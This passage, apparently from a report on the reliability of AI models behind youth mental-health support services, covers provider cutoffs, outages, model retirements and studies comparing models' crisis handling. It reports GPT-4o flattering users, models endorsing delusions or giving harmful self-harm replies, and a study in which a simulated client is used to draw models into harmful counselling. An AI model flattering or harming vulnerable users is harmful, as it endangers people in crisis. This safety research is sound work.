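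A gateway makes it easier to connect to another model but does not reduce the work of revalidating a service. The coding and role-play apps are good evidence that switching is technically easy, but they provide almost no evidence about a service that has to revalidate.

### Customers cut off for commercial reasons

Coding apps have also had the clearest commercial disputes with providers. In spring 2025, Windsurf, a coding app that used Claude, was negotiating a sale to OpenAI for about $3 billion. Less than a month after the press reported a deal, Anthropic told Windsurf it would lose direct access to some Claude models within five days, according to Ramzanali and Rajan. Some frustrated users moved to competing apps.

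Anthropic said it was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships", and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also sold its own coding product, Claude Code, which gave it a second reason to weaken Windsurf. OpenAI never completed the purchase, and another company bought Windsurf. The app survived the dispute and later offered Claude again, alongside models from several other companies. But five days would be far too short for the support service to revalidate a replacement.

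In January 2026, Anthropic stopped xAI from using Claude through Cursor, a coding app. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that xAI had been using Cursor to help train and test its own model. Cursor was Anthropic's customer and xAI was Cursor's, so a provider can cut off its customers' users as well as its direct customers. Anthropic had also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test its forthcoming GPT-5 model.

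All three disputes involved a rival AI company, and a provider is unlikely to see a charity that counsels teenagers as a rival. OpenAI's suspension of a toymaker is a closer parallel to services for vulnerable users, but that dispute was about safety. Still, Brookings notes that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product, which could cover apps as well as models. A wellbeing service could be at risk if its provider launched a similar product and enforced such a term strictly.

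### The American government's ban on Claude

Public bodies have lost access to a provider through a government order. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. PBS reported that Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months to do so.

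The State Department, the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services stopped using Claude the following Monday, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026). Federal technology leaders told The Hill (2026) that thousands of health department employees had only a few hours to save their chats and coding projects. FedScoop reported that agencies faced having to change or end uses such as coding assistance and workflow automation, and that some moved to other providers. These tools were for staff, and losing a service for patients at such short notice could do more harm.

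A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, then paused the ban on 26 March but gave the government seven days to appeal before her order took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing for the government, announced that it had put Anthropic back on its lists (GSA, 2026). In August, Lin permanently blocked the wider ban but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). She called the government's action unlawful retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026).

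In a separate case with the opposite outcome, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one on 25 September that the Pentagon could use a different rule to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. If the Pentagon ran a counselling service for soldiers, the service would have to use another model.

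In this dispute, the customers' own government gave the order, and Anthropic wanted to keep selling, so even a very good contract with the provider would not have kept the agencies connected. A second model they had already tested might have let them keep working.

### A duty to treat customers alike

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a law to stop providers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers. It would cover price, speed, reliability and access, including when the provider owns a competing app or has invested in one. It would also forbid providers from charging customers for switching or for using several models, and from using a customer's private business information to compete with that customer. Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service. They could still charge more for faster service and refuse customers for reasons such as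 sanctions, fraud and security.

Governments have long imposed similar duties on railways and telephone companies, and English courts imposed them on inns as early as the fourteenth century. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue that AI models are now just as essential to the businesses that build on them. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already limits how the largest online platforms treat businesses that depend on them, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

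The opposing view is that suppliers may choose their customers. A provider has limited computing capacity and is understandably reluctant to help a rival train a competing model. Brookings notes that American law does not necessarily stop even a monopolist from refusing to deal with a competitor. It adds that a refusal may do little harm as long as the customer can switch to an equally capable model, including a cheap Chinese open-weight one. It still favours a rule against unreasonable discrimination, because the few large providers could all exclude the same competitor.

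Ramzanali and Rajan respond to the point about switching by saying that a market where the leader keeps changing may be a "serial monopoly", in which each company exploits its customers while it is ahead. This is plausible for a start-up that needs the best available coding model, but less convincing for a support service that does not.

The proposed duty would solve only part of the problem for services with vulnerable users. A provider would find it harder to favour its own wellbeing app, and published policies on refusing service would help a charity to plan. But a provider could still retire a model at short notice or tighten its filter on talk of self-harm, as long as it treated similar customers the same way. A minimum notice period would do more for these services.

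The duty could also make providers slower to act against an unsafe product. The draft's exceptions cover illegal activity and security incidents but do not mention lawful products such as a toy that gives children dangerous answers. A provider that cut off the toymaker could argue that this was reasonable discrimination, and it would probably win, but an explicit exception for users' safety would make that argument unnecessary.

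### Buyers missing from the data

Most of this evidence comes from public documents and list prices, but large customers often negotiate in private. Their contracts may include discounts, reserved computing capacity or longer notice before a provider retires a model. A charity paying the list price could therefore be worse off than its larger competitors without outsiders being able to tell. Some providers may also privately give charities better terms.

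According to Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running models, and its customers are mostly young technology companies. It publishes an app's usage only if the app is among the 20 largest users of at least one model. The invented support service would use about 430 million tokens a week. In April 2025, the tenth-largest app in Fradkin's data used 6.4 billion, about 15 times as many, so a service of this size would probably never appear in the published data.

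Azure's customers are more established businesses, and a16z surveyed some of the largest companies in the world. Ramp's sample is broader, but it records which companies a business pays, not how long the business tested a model or whether it tried to leave a provider and gave up. None of these studies measures how often small clinics and charities change provider, or what it costs them. A survey could ask each service when it last changed its model, who decided to change it, and how much testing the service did before users started using the new one.

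## Records of outages and model retirements

A service can lose its model even if its operators are satisfied with the provider. Outages start without warning and usually end within hours. Retirements are permanent, but the provider normally announces the date in advance, so the service has some time to test a replacement.

### What causes outages

OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. OpenAI published detailed reports on three of them, and all three began with a change to equipment or settings around the models.

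On 14 July, OpenAI changed how it directed web traffic, which sent too much of it to a small part of its capacity. Some people could not load ChatGPT or sign in for about 40 minutes, until engineers reversed the change. OpenAI (2026) lists only the ChatGPT website as affected, so services using the API were probably unaffected.

The failure on 23 July was more serious and started at another company, an infrastructure provider. The provider's maintenance system extended routine work to more network equipment than intended and removed routes that carried traffic into and out of a region. After the network recovered, the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic switched on and caused a second wave of errors. OpenAI's 2026 report on that day lists the API among the affected products. The trouble lasted from 3:44 pm to 10:26 pm British time, with a partial recovery in the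 middle. If the invented support service had been without its model for that whole period, it would have lost about 92 conversations, two of them with a teenager in crisis.

OpenAI does not name the infrastructure provider. Notebookcheck mentions a report by Microsoft's Azure cloud, dated 23 July, about its West US region, so Azure is a plausible candidate.

Two days later, OpenAI released a configuration update that did not work with an internal service that handles sign-in and other functions. Engineers removed the update after 51 minutes, but a bug in the deployment system let it go out again, causing another 34 minutes of errors, according to OpenAI's 2026 report on 25 July. The API failed both times. A support service that told its users everything was working again at the first sign of recovery would have had to correct that message on both 23 and 25 July.

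These three incidents may be unusual, since providers rarely explain a failure in such detail. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure companies from January 2025 to October 2026 and found that 95% of status reports give no root cause. Among model-provider disruptions with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud supplier, 20% from a new deployment or configuration, 19% from too much demand, 15% from software bugs and 14% from network routing. Wu's analysis covers 709 disruptions that mattered to developers and lasted 1 to 24 hours. If only 5% of those have a stated cause, the percentages describe about 35 incidents. Providers may also find it easier to explain a failure when a supplier was to blame.

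*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which drew on better information by examining incidents inside Microsoft, also found that infrastructure was the main cause of failures in the company's language model services.

### How often models fail, and for how long

Wu analysed 303 disruptions at Anthropic, about 14 a month, and 175 at OpenAI, about eight a month. OpenAI's lasted longer on average, at 5.1 hours against 2.8 for Anthropic, so their total durations were similar, at 887 hours for OpenAI and 838 for Anthropic. Google had only 37 disruptions, which could mean that its models failed less often or that it reported fewer failures.

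Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, measured recovery times for eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, using records up to August 2024. The median incident took 1.23 hours to resolve at OpenAI's API and 0.77 hours at Anthropic's. Some long incidents raised the averages to 2.56 and 2.81 hours. More than 90% ended within ten hours, but about 6% to 8% lasted over a day. These records predate the models now on sale, so they are a better guide to the pattern of failures than to the current rate.

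Failures peaked between 8 am and 4 pm Pacific time, and OpenAI and Anthropic had more of them on weekdays. In Britain that is 4 pm to midnight, when teenagers are home from school, so a British youth service could lose more conversations than a calculation based on an average hour suggests.

ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) describes an analysis by Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector. Ookla counted the days on which an AI app received more than ten times its usual number of complaints. Four major apps had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of which were Claude's. Claude was gaining users quickly, and more users send more complaints, so reliability may have declined less than these numbers imply.

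### Turning availability into hours

Providers usually report reliability as the percentage of time their service is available. An average month has 730 hours, so 99.5% availability means losing 0.5% of 730 hours, or about 3.65 hours a month.

Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) calls Claude's availability in early 2026 substandard for business software. Availability had improved by late August, according to Anthropic's status page (2026). The table converts both sources' availability figures, and Notebookcheck's figure for OpenAI, into conversations lost by the invented service, assuming even traffic and complete loss of the model during outages.

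| Connection and 90-day period | Availability | Hours lost a month | Conversations lost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API, to late April 2026 (Uptime Institute) | 99.05% | 6.9 | 95 |
| Claude API, to 26 August 2026 (Anthropic) | 99.46% | 3.9 | 54 |
| OpenAI APIs, to 4 September 2026 (Notebookcheck) | 99.94% | 0.4 | 6 |

At the lowest availability, the service would lose about two crisis conversations a month. At the highest, it would lose one every eight months.

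But these percentages can understate the downtime that affected customers experience. Chu and colleagues explain that OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage, which affects a fairly small share of users, as 0.3 of a minute of major outage. When they applied the same rule to Anthropic's API, 1,675 minutes of outage up to August 2024 shrank to 502, because every outage was partial. Under this rule, 99.5% availability could mean 3.65 hours of total failure a month or about 12 hours of partial failure, and an affected customer loses the full 12 hours.

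The published figures are also averages. In *Users may experience elevated error rate in Codex* (2026), OpenAI warns that a customer's own availability may vary with its subscription, its model and the features it uses. OpenAI's figure of 99.94% amounts to 1.3 hours lost in 90 days, but on 23 and 25 July, within that period, some API customers had errors during incidents lasting about eight hours in total.

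Wu's totals come to roughly 40 hours of disruption a month for each of OpenAI and Anthropic, many times the downtime calculated from their availability figures. Many of these disruptions affected only one model or a coding tool, so no single customer would have experienced them all. The support service's own hours of disruption fall somewhere between the two figures, and the service could measure them by logging every failed request.

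### 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed within 80 minutes of each other on Thursday 3 September 2026. Grok is made by xAI, which belongs to SpaceX and also calls itself SpaceXAI. The times below come from company statements to WIRED and from copies of the providers' status records, including Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) for Claude and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) for OpenAI. Pacific time was seven hours behind UTC.

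| Product | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:05 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17 (fix in place) or 16:55 (incident closed) | A routing error |

The length of the overlap depends on which of OpenAI's two end times is used. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. If OpenAI's fix worked as soon as it was in place, the overlap was 34 minutes.

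Services that use an API may have had more options than people using the chatbots. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the Claude and Grok APIs failed. OpenAI's incident affected parts of ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, but the published records do not list its API. A service that had already tested an OpenAI model could perhaps have switched to it.

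There is good circumstantial evidence that Claude and Grok shared a computing site. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Anthropic is one of those partners, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that it agreed in May to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) says that users received "overloaded" messages, which would make sense if Anthropic had suddenly lost part of its capacity.

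But neither company has confirmed the connection. SpaceXAI did not name the partners or say which building failed. Anthropic did not mention an outside supplier, although it had blamed a cloud provider for a different fault six days earlier. If Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1, Grok was presumably running somewhere else. The failure would then have had to affect both sites or hit Colossus II, a second SpaceXAI data centre where Anthropic also rents capacity, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). A shared site is the most likely explanation for the Claude and Grok failures, but it remains an inference.

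Nothing links OpenAI's outage to Memphis. Its routing error began more than an hour after the other failures and has a separate explanation. Many reports blamed a fault in Azure's East US region, which would have connected all three companies, but Notebookcheck found no such incident in Azure's records. Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud also reported no downtime, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, denied any significant problem, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. People who could not reach Claude or Grok may have added to the load on ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not say so. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google recorded no incident.

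If a problem in Memphis did take down both Claude and Grok, it was a common-cause failure, meaning that one event disabled systems that customers thought were separate. Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different providers, but their data end in August 2024, nearly two years before Anthropic began renting computers from SpaceX. A service that used Claude and Grok to back each other up in 2026 could not have relied on that finding.

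### What status pages leave out

Providers write their own status pages, and the entries often appear late. During a ChatGPT failure on 10 April 2024, complaints on Downdetector became abnormally high at about 17:30, and OpenAI recorded the start of its investigation at 17:56. Engineers then needed nearly three hours to find the fault and ten minutes to repair it. On 3 September 2026, Downdetector reports again spiked before the official entries appeared, according to Notebookcheck. A support service that waited for the status page before acting could leave teenagers without an answer for half an hour.

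Full explanations of incidents are rare. Only 6% of the incident reports that Chu and colleagues studied included a postmortem, which is a later account of what went wrong. *Incidents in the news*, a post on the engineer's blog Surfing Complexity, found no details of what failed at Anthropic on 13 November 2026. A customer who doesn't know the cause of a failure cannot judge whether it is likely to happen again or whether a second provider shares the weakness.

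The largest gap in these records is how outages affect the people who use downstream services. A status page might record 40 minutes of errors, but not that a teenager was halfway through describing an overdose when the replies stopped. The providers' customers publish little about these effects either. The University of Iowa posted a notice about simultaneous problems at Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and said it had not yet seen any direct impact on campus users. This is reassuring for a university with other tools available, but it has little bearing on how an outage would affect a helpline's users.

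Wu measured effects on customers, but in cryptocurrency trading. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell by about a third (95% confidence interval 8% to 51%). Programs already in use kept trading because they do not call a language model for each trade. A support chatbot needs the model for each reply, so the same outage could stop it completely, unless fixed rules can handle part of the conversation, as they did in Alongside's 2024 design.

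### Notice before a retirement

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, which is long for the industry. At the end of 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days for publicly released models. Google listed a retirement date for each stable Gemini model on its cloud platform, typically about a year after release. Google's customers therefore know roughly how long a model will last when they start using it, but those who adopt it ten months after release typically have only about two months before it is retired.

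None of these periods is long enough to compare two models safely on real users. The support service would need 2,300 crisis conversations with each model, but it has only about 400 in 60 days and 1,200 in six months. It would have to rely on staged conversations, and with 60 days' notice its clinicians would have to start on them almost immediately.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the parameters of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. This would allow Anthropic to bring back an old model, but it did not promise customers that it would do so.

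### Fixed versions and moving names

A customer can often choose between two kinds of model name. A dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refers to one version until the provider retires it. An undated name, such as gpt-4o, refers to whichever version the provider currently recommends. In October 2024, OpenAI moved the name gpt-4o from the May version to the August one, so customers who used the undated name got the newer model without changing their software. Google had similar names ending in "latest", and in late 2025 it promised two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind one.

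The dated name is usually the better choice for a service that has tested its model carefully. But if nobody at a small charity reads the retirement email, requests to the dated version will eventually fail and the service will stop. With the undated name, the service would keep running on a model that nobody there had tested.

A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to look for unannounced changes. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token it might choose. The researchers sent the same very short requests every hour to 189 API connections at ten providers and recorded these probabilities. A lasting shift suggests that the provider has altered the model or the software that runs it. In just over four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 29 connections and seven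 providers.

Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year for one model at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $332 for repeatedly giving the model an exam. Even a small charity could afford the hourly checks, but they require the supplier to reveal the probabilities, which not all suppliers do. The checks can show that a model has changed, but clinicians would still have to find out whether it had become worse at recognising a crisis. Many of the 37 changes may have made no difference that a user would notice.

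### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it immediately withdrew GPT-4o and other older models from the app. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that was probably several hundred thousand people.

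OpenAI kept dated versions of GPT-4o available to developers through its API after 13 February. That month, after about three months' notice, it withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest, an API name that pointed to whichever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using. A teenager who confided in a dated version through a support service could therefore have kept talking to it after ChatGPT users lost access to GPT-4o.

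Some users said that losing GPT-4o felt like losing a friend or a partner. Others said its warmth had helped them cope with loneliness, illness or disability, and some simply preferred its writing. People who felt strongly were the most likely to post, so these accounts show that some users were distressed but not how many. They also don't show that the model had been good for those users. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, behavior that can also make people attached to a model. Controlled comparisons are needed to determine whether GPT-4o's successors treat vulnerable people more safely.

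The dispute also showed that a large enough group of direct customers can get a retirement reversed, at least for a few months. Users of a downstream service have no such influence, and many do not know which model they are talking to. The provider sends its retirement notice to the service that holds the account. Unless the service tells its users, a teenager who has written to it every night for a year will find out when the replies start to sound different.

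## Controlled comparisons: what a change of model does to safety

When a provider retires a model, a support service can give a teenager different answers even if its app, instructions and counsellors stay the same. Researchers measure this effect by sending the same messages and instructions to several models and scoring the replies.

### One script, three OpenAI models

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran the comparison closest to a forced upgrade. A clinical psychologist wrote scripts for 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six with an AI companion. Each script has ten fixed user messages, in which the user discloses a problem, presses for advice, becomes more attached or distressed, and reaches some resolution. The researchers ran each script five times on each of three OpenAI models, with the same short instructions to be warm, supportive and honest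 about not being a therapist. This produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies, which an AI model scored from 1 to 10 on six aspects of psychological safety.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Weighted total of all six | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

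The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the models were really the same. GPT-5-mini detected danger more reliably than GPT-4o, but it also more readily gave advice better left to a professional. The weighted overall score hardly changed, so a service that looked only at that score would have missed both differences.

The differences between the models were larger at particular moments than on average. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis detection on the second and third messages, and it failed to recognise the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. In a script about suicidal thoughts, GPT-4o scored 6.0 on its first reply and GPT-5-mini scored 8.6. GPT-4o caught up only around the ninth message, after the user had made the danger completely explicit.

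A script about panic attacks showed the opposite result. GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64, and every GPT-4o run scored higher than every GPT-5-mini run. But each single-script comparison rests on five runs per model, and 14 scripts with six scores each make 84 such comparisons, so a few of the gaps may be due to chance. The overall changes in crisis detection and advice safety are more reliable because they draw on 70 conversations per model.

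GPT-5-mini was more consistent than GPT-4o in crisis detection (standard deviation 1.03, compared with 2.26) but less consistent in advice safety (1.56, compared with 1.05). A weakness that appears in two runs out of five is easy to miss in testing and harder for a service to plan around than one that appears every time.

The study's scoring tool belongs to a company that Michael Keeman founded, and no human experts had checked its scores. The models differ in size and type as well as age. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and o4-mini is a reasoning model that the researchers included by mistake. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a newer generation from that of a smaller model. A service that gives its model detailed instructions might also see smaller differences than one that gives it only a few sentences.

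The empathy result also does not settle the complaints about GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT, because Keeman and Keeman tested a fixed version from August 2024, while ChatGPT's users had talked to a version that OpenAI kept updating.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on excerpts from participants' chatbot conversations, also provides evidence that crisis handling has improved. GPT-4o discouraged self-harm 30% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 70% of the time. The much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano did so 63% of the time, so size made little difference within that generation. Among Anthropic's models, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 (52%) did better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 (28%).

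### Differences between providers

A service that moves to another company's model may see a much bigger change. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) sent each of 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets three times to five models, with no instructions. A team that included psychologists and people with experience of mental illness wrote a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), and GPT-4o mini scored the replies on it.

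| Model | Harmful replies about self-harm | Harmful replies about suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 17.5% | 6.4% |

On self-harm, Grok 4 Fast gave harmful replies nearly 15 times as often as GPT-5 nano. The gap between the two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano, is less certain, because it comes from 12 harmful replies against 5, out of 417 each. Their average scores on suicidal thoughts differ more clearly, at 3.67 for GPT-4o mini and 4.93 for GPT-5 nano. A reply that scores 4 is typically caring and encourages the user to get help but leaves out something, such as checking the immediate risk.

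The AI judge's scores were within one point of a human expert's for 84% of replies, while two human experts' scores were that close for 95%. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was also one of the models tested, but it gave its own replies the lowest average score, so bias towards them seems unlikely.

Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI tested finished products rather than bare models. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user held 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The user played one of six people, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl, who had either suicidal thoughts or a suicide plan. GPT-5.4 flagged harmful behaviour, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs or discouraging professional care.

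At least five flags appeared in 10.0% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 5, 16.7% with GPT-5.5, 35.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82.5% with Grok 4.3. The share was 76.7% for the companion app Replika and between 85.0% and 92.5% for three characters on Character.AI, another companion app. The character presented as a therapist had the highest share.

Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations but often did harm anyway, so a service testing a new model has to check how it responds to a crisis as well as whether it notices one. The rate of harm also changed with the stage of the crisis. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23% when the user had suicidal thoughts to 10% when the user had a plan, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but the study does not report how often they would have agreed with GPT-5.4's flags. The results are also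 for whole products, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from the underlying model.

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models acting as counsellors. A simulated client tried to draw each model into harmful behaviour, such as blaming the client or encouraging dependence. The first attempt succeeded between 53% and 87% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers' software could revise its approach up to five times, the range was 91% to 99.7%, so most of the difference between models disappeared. These rates probably overstate the danger to a typical teenager, who is not trying to make the model fail. The study also used small or older models and counted fairly mild lapses.

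Claude Haiku 4.5 had the second-worst result on those first attempts, but it was one of the two safest models in another comparison. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations between six models and distressed users, some of whom also held a delusional belief. Fewer than 5% of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed the delusion, compared with 41% from Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% from three smaller models. In conversations with distress alone, all six models stayed below 6%. A service that tested only ordinary distress would therefore have missed how much the models differ with delusional users.

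### What better instructions can repair

A service whose new model behaves worse can rewrite the instructions it gives the model. Hopkins and colleagues' definition of lost control depends on whether any such change would restore the old behaviour. Aquilina and colleagues provide some evidence on this, having tried several remedies on the four models that had often endorsed delusions.

Permanent safety instructions raised the odds that a model would direct the user to help by 71%, but they didn't significantly reduce its endorsement of delusions. Endorsement did fall significantly when, before each reply, the model assessed whether the user held delusional beliefs and then wrote itself a recommendation on how to respond. Even then, models directed delusional users to help less often than they did other distressed users.

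The assessment was also unreliable. One small model missed 80% of the delusional messages, and another wrongly flagged 62% of the ordinary ones. Larger models might follow such instructions better, but a service would still have to test the rewritten instructions before assuming they had solved the problem.

### Newer versions are not steadily safer

The improvement from GPT-4o to its successors did not continue with every release. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) sent ten prompts about suicide and self-harm to several models, 100 times each. GPT-5 gave harmful replies 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%. On eating disorders, the rates were 18%, 58% and 54%.

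Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash. Ash's model gave harmful replies to only 0.4% of the self-harm prompts, and the company benefits if general-purpose models look dangerous by comparison. That commercial interest doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did so much worse than GPT-5. However, ten prompts are a narrow basis for ranking models.

A cheaper version can also be less safe. The Washington Times (2026) reported a study in *JAMA Psychiatry* in which the free version of ChatGPT was the most likely to affirm statements typical of psychosis.

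In general tests, an upgrade can raise a model's average score and still make some answers worse. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions on knowledge, mathematics and following instructions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average rose on all three subjects, but the success rate fell reliably by at least 20 percentage points on 8.3% of the instruction-following tasks. If the same happened with crisis messages, a service's average could improve while its new model regularly failed on wording that the old one had handled correctly.

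The next upgrade lowered the instruction-following score by 3.9 points. Almost all of that drop disappeared when Xu and Wu ignored small differences in formatting. A human reader might not care about such differences, but an app that alerts a counsellor only when it receives an exact word, such as "HIGH", could stop sending alerts.

### Changes under the same name

Early evidence that models change over time came in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks (recounted in Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). When they asked the same version the same questions twice, the answers disagreed 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other. A service that compares two models therefore needs to know how much an unchanged model varies, or it may mistake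 ordinary variation for a change in safety.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) gives a more recent example. In August 2025, the model behind the API name for ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour in conversations that could encourage delusions. In October, the model behind the same name showed roughly the opposite. The August figures came from an earlier benchmark, so differences in how the tests were run may account for part of the reversal. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that such changes also mean a service's users may not get the model named in its safety documents.

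*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block an update until it passes the service's own tests. The checks work when the service chooses when to adopt a new dated version of a model, but they cannot stop a provider from changing the model behind an existing name.

A service can also change its model's behaviour by accident. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it harmful, and asked it questions with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. A service that turns reasoning down to save money should test the model again, even if the provider has changed nothing.

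### How many test conversations a service needs

Suppose the invented support service wants to show that a new model misses fewer than 1% of crises. If a model misses a fraction *p* of them, the chance that it catches the crisis in all *n* independent test conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model that misses 1%, the chance of catching all 300 in a test of that size is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So if the new model catches all 300, the service can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%.

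Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of conversations needed is about 3 divided by the highest acceptable miss rate. A limit of 5% requires about 60 conversations, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

Comparing two models with each other takes far more: 2,300 crisis conversations with each to tell a 1% miss rate from a 2% one.

The 300-conversation test is still hard to pass. A model that misses 0.5% of crises on average, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 conversations without a miss. A model that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance. If staff decide in advance to allow one miss, they need about 470 conversations instead of 300.

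The conversations also have to differ. Running Keeman and Keeman's 14 scripts 20 times each would produce 280 conversations, but none would test a kind of crisis that the scripts leave out. Kaplan handles a similar problem by counting six paraphrases of a question as one independent test.

Clinicians working with Stamatis and colleagues read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on how often Ash fails to offer resources in a crisis is 0.5% of all conversations. But most of those conversations involve no crisis. Among those that do, the failure rate could be as high as about 39% at the same confidence level, because the sample included only six.

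Finding 300 crises by reading random conversations would have meant reading about 30,000. In the invented service, where 2% of conversations are crises, it would take 15,000, or six weeks of traffic. Staged conversations are more practical, but the clinicians writing them may not think of everything users say. One Ash user referred to self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours, which the app's separate safety filter missed but its main model interpreted correctly.

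### What revalidation costs

Revalidation makes it harder to switch models because test results apply only to one combination of model, instructions and settings. When the model changes, the service can reuse its test conversations, but clinicians have to score the new model's replies.

The studies above include no price for this work, so the following figures are assumptions. Each test conversation takes a clinician 10 minutes to prepare, and two clinicians then spend 15 minutes each reading and scoring it. A clinician's time costs £50 an hour, including overheads.

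- One conversation takes 40 minutes, so 300 take 200 hours and cost £10,000.
- A second set of 300, to test for harmful advice, brings the total to £20,000.
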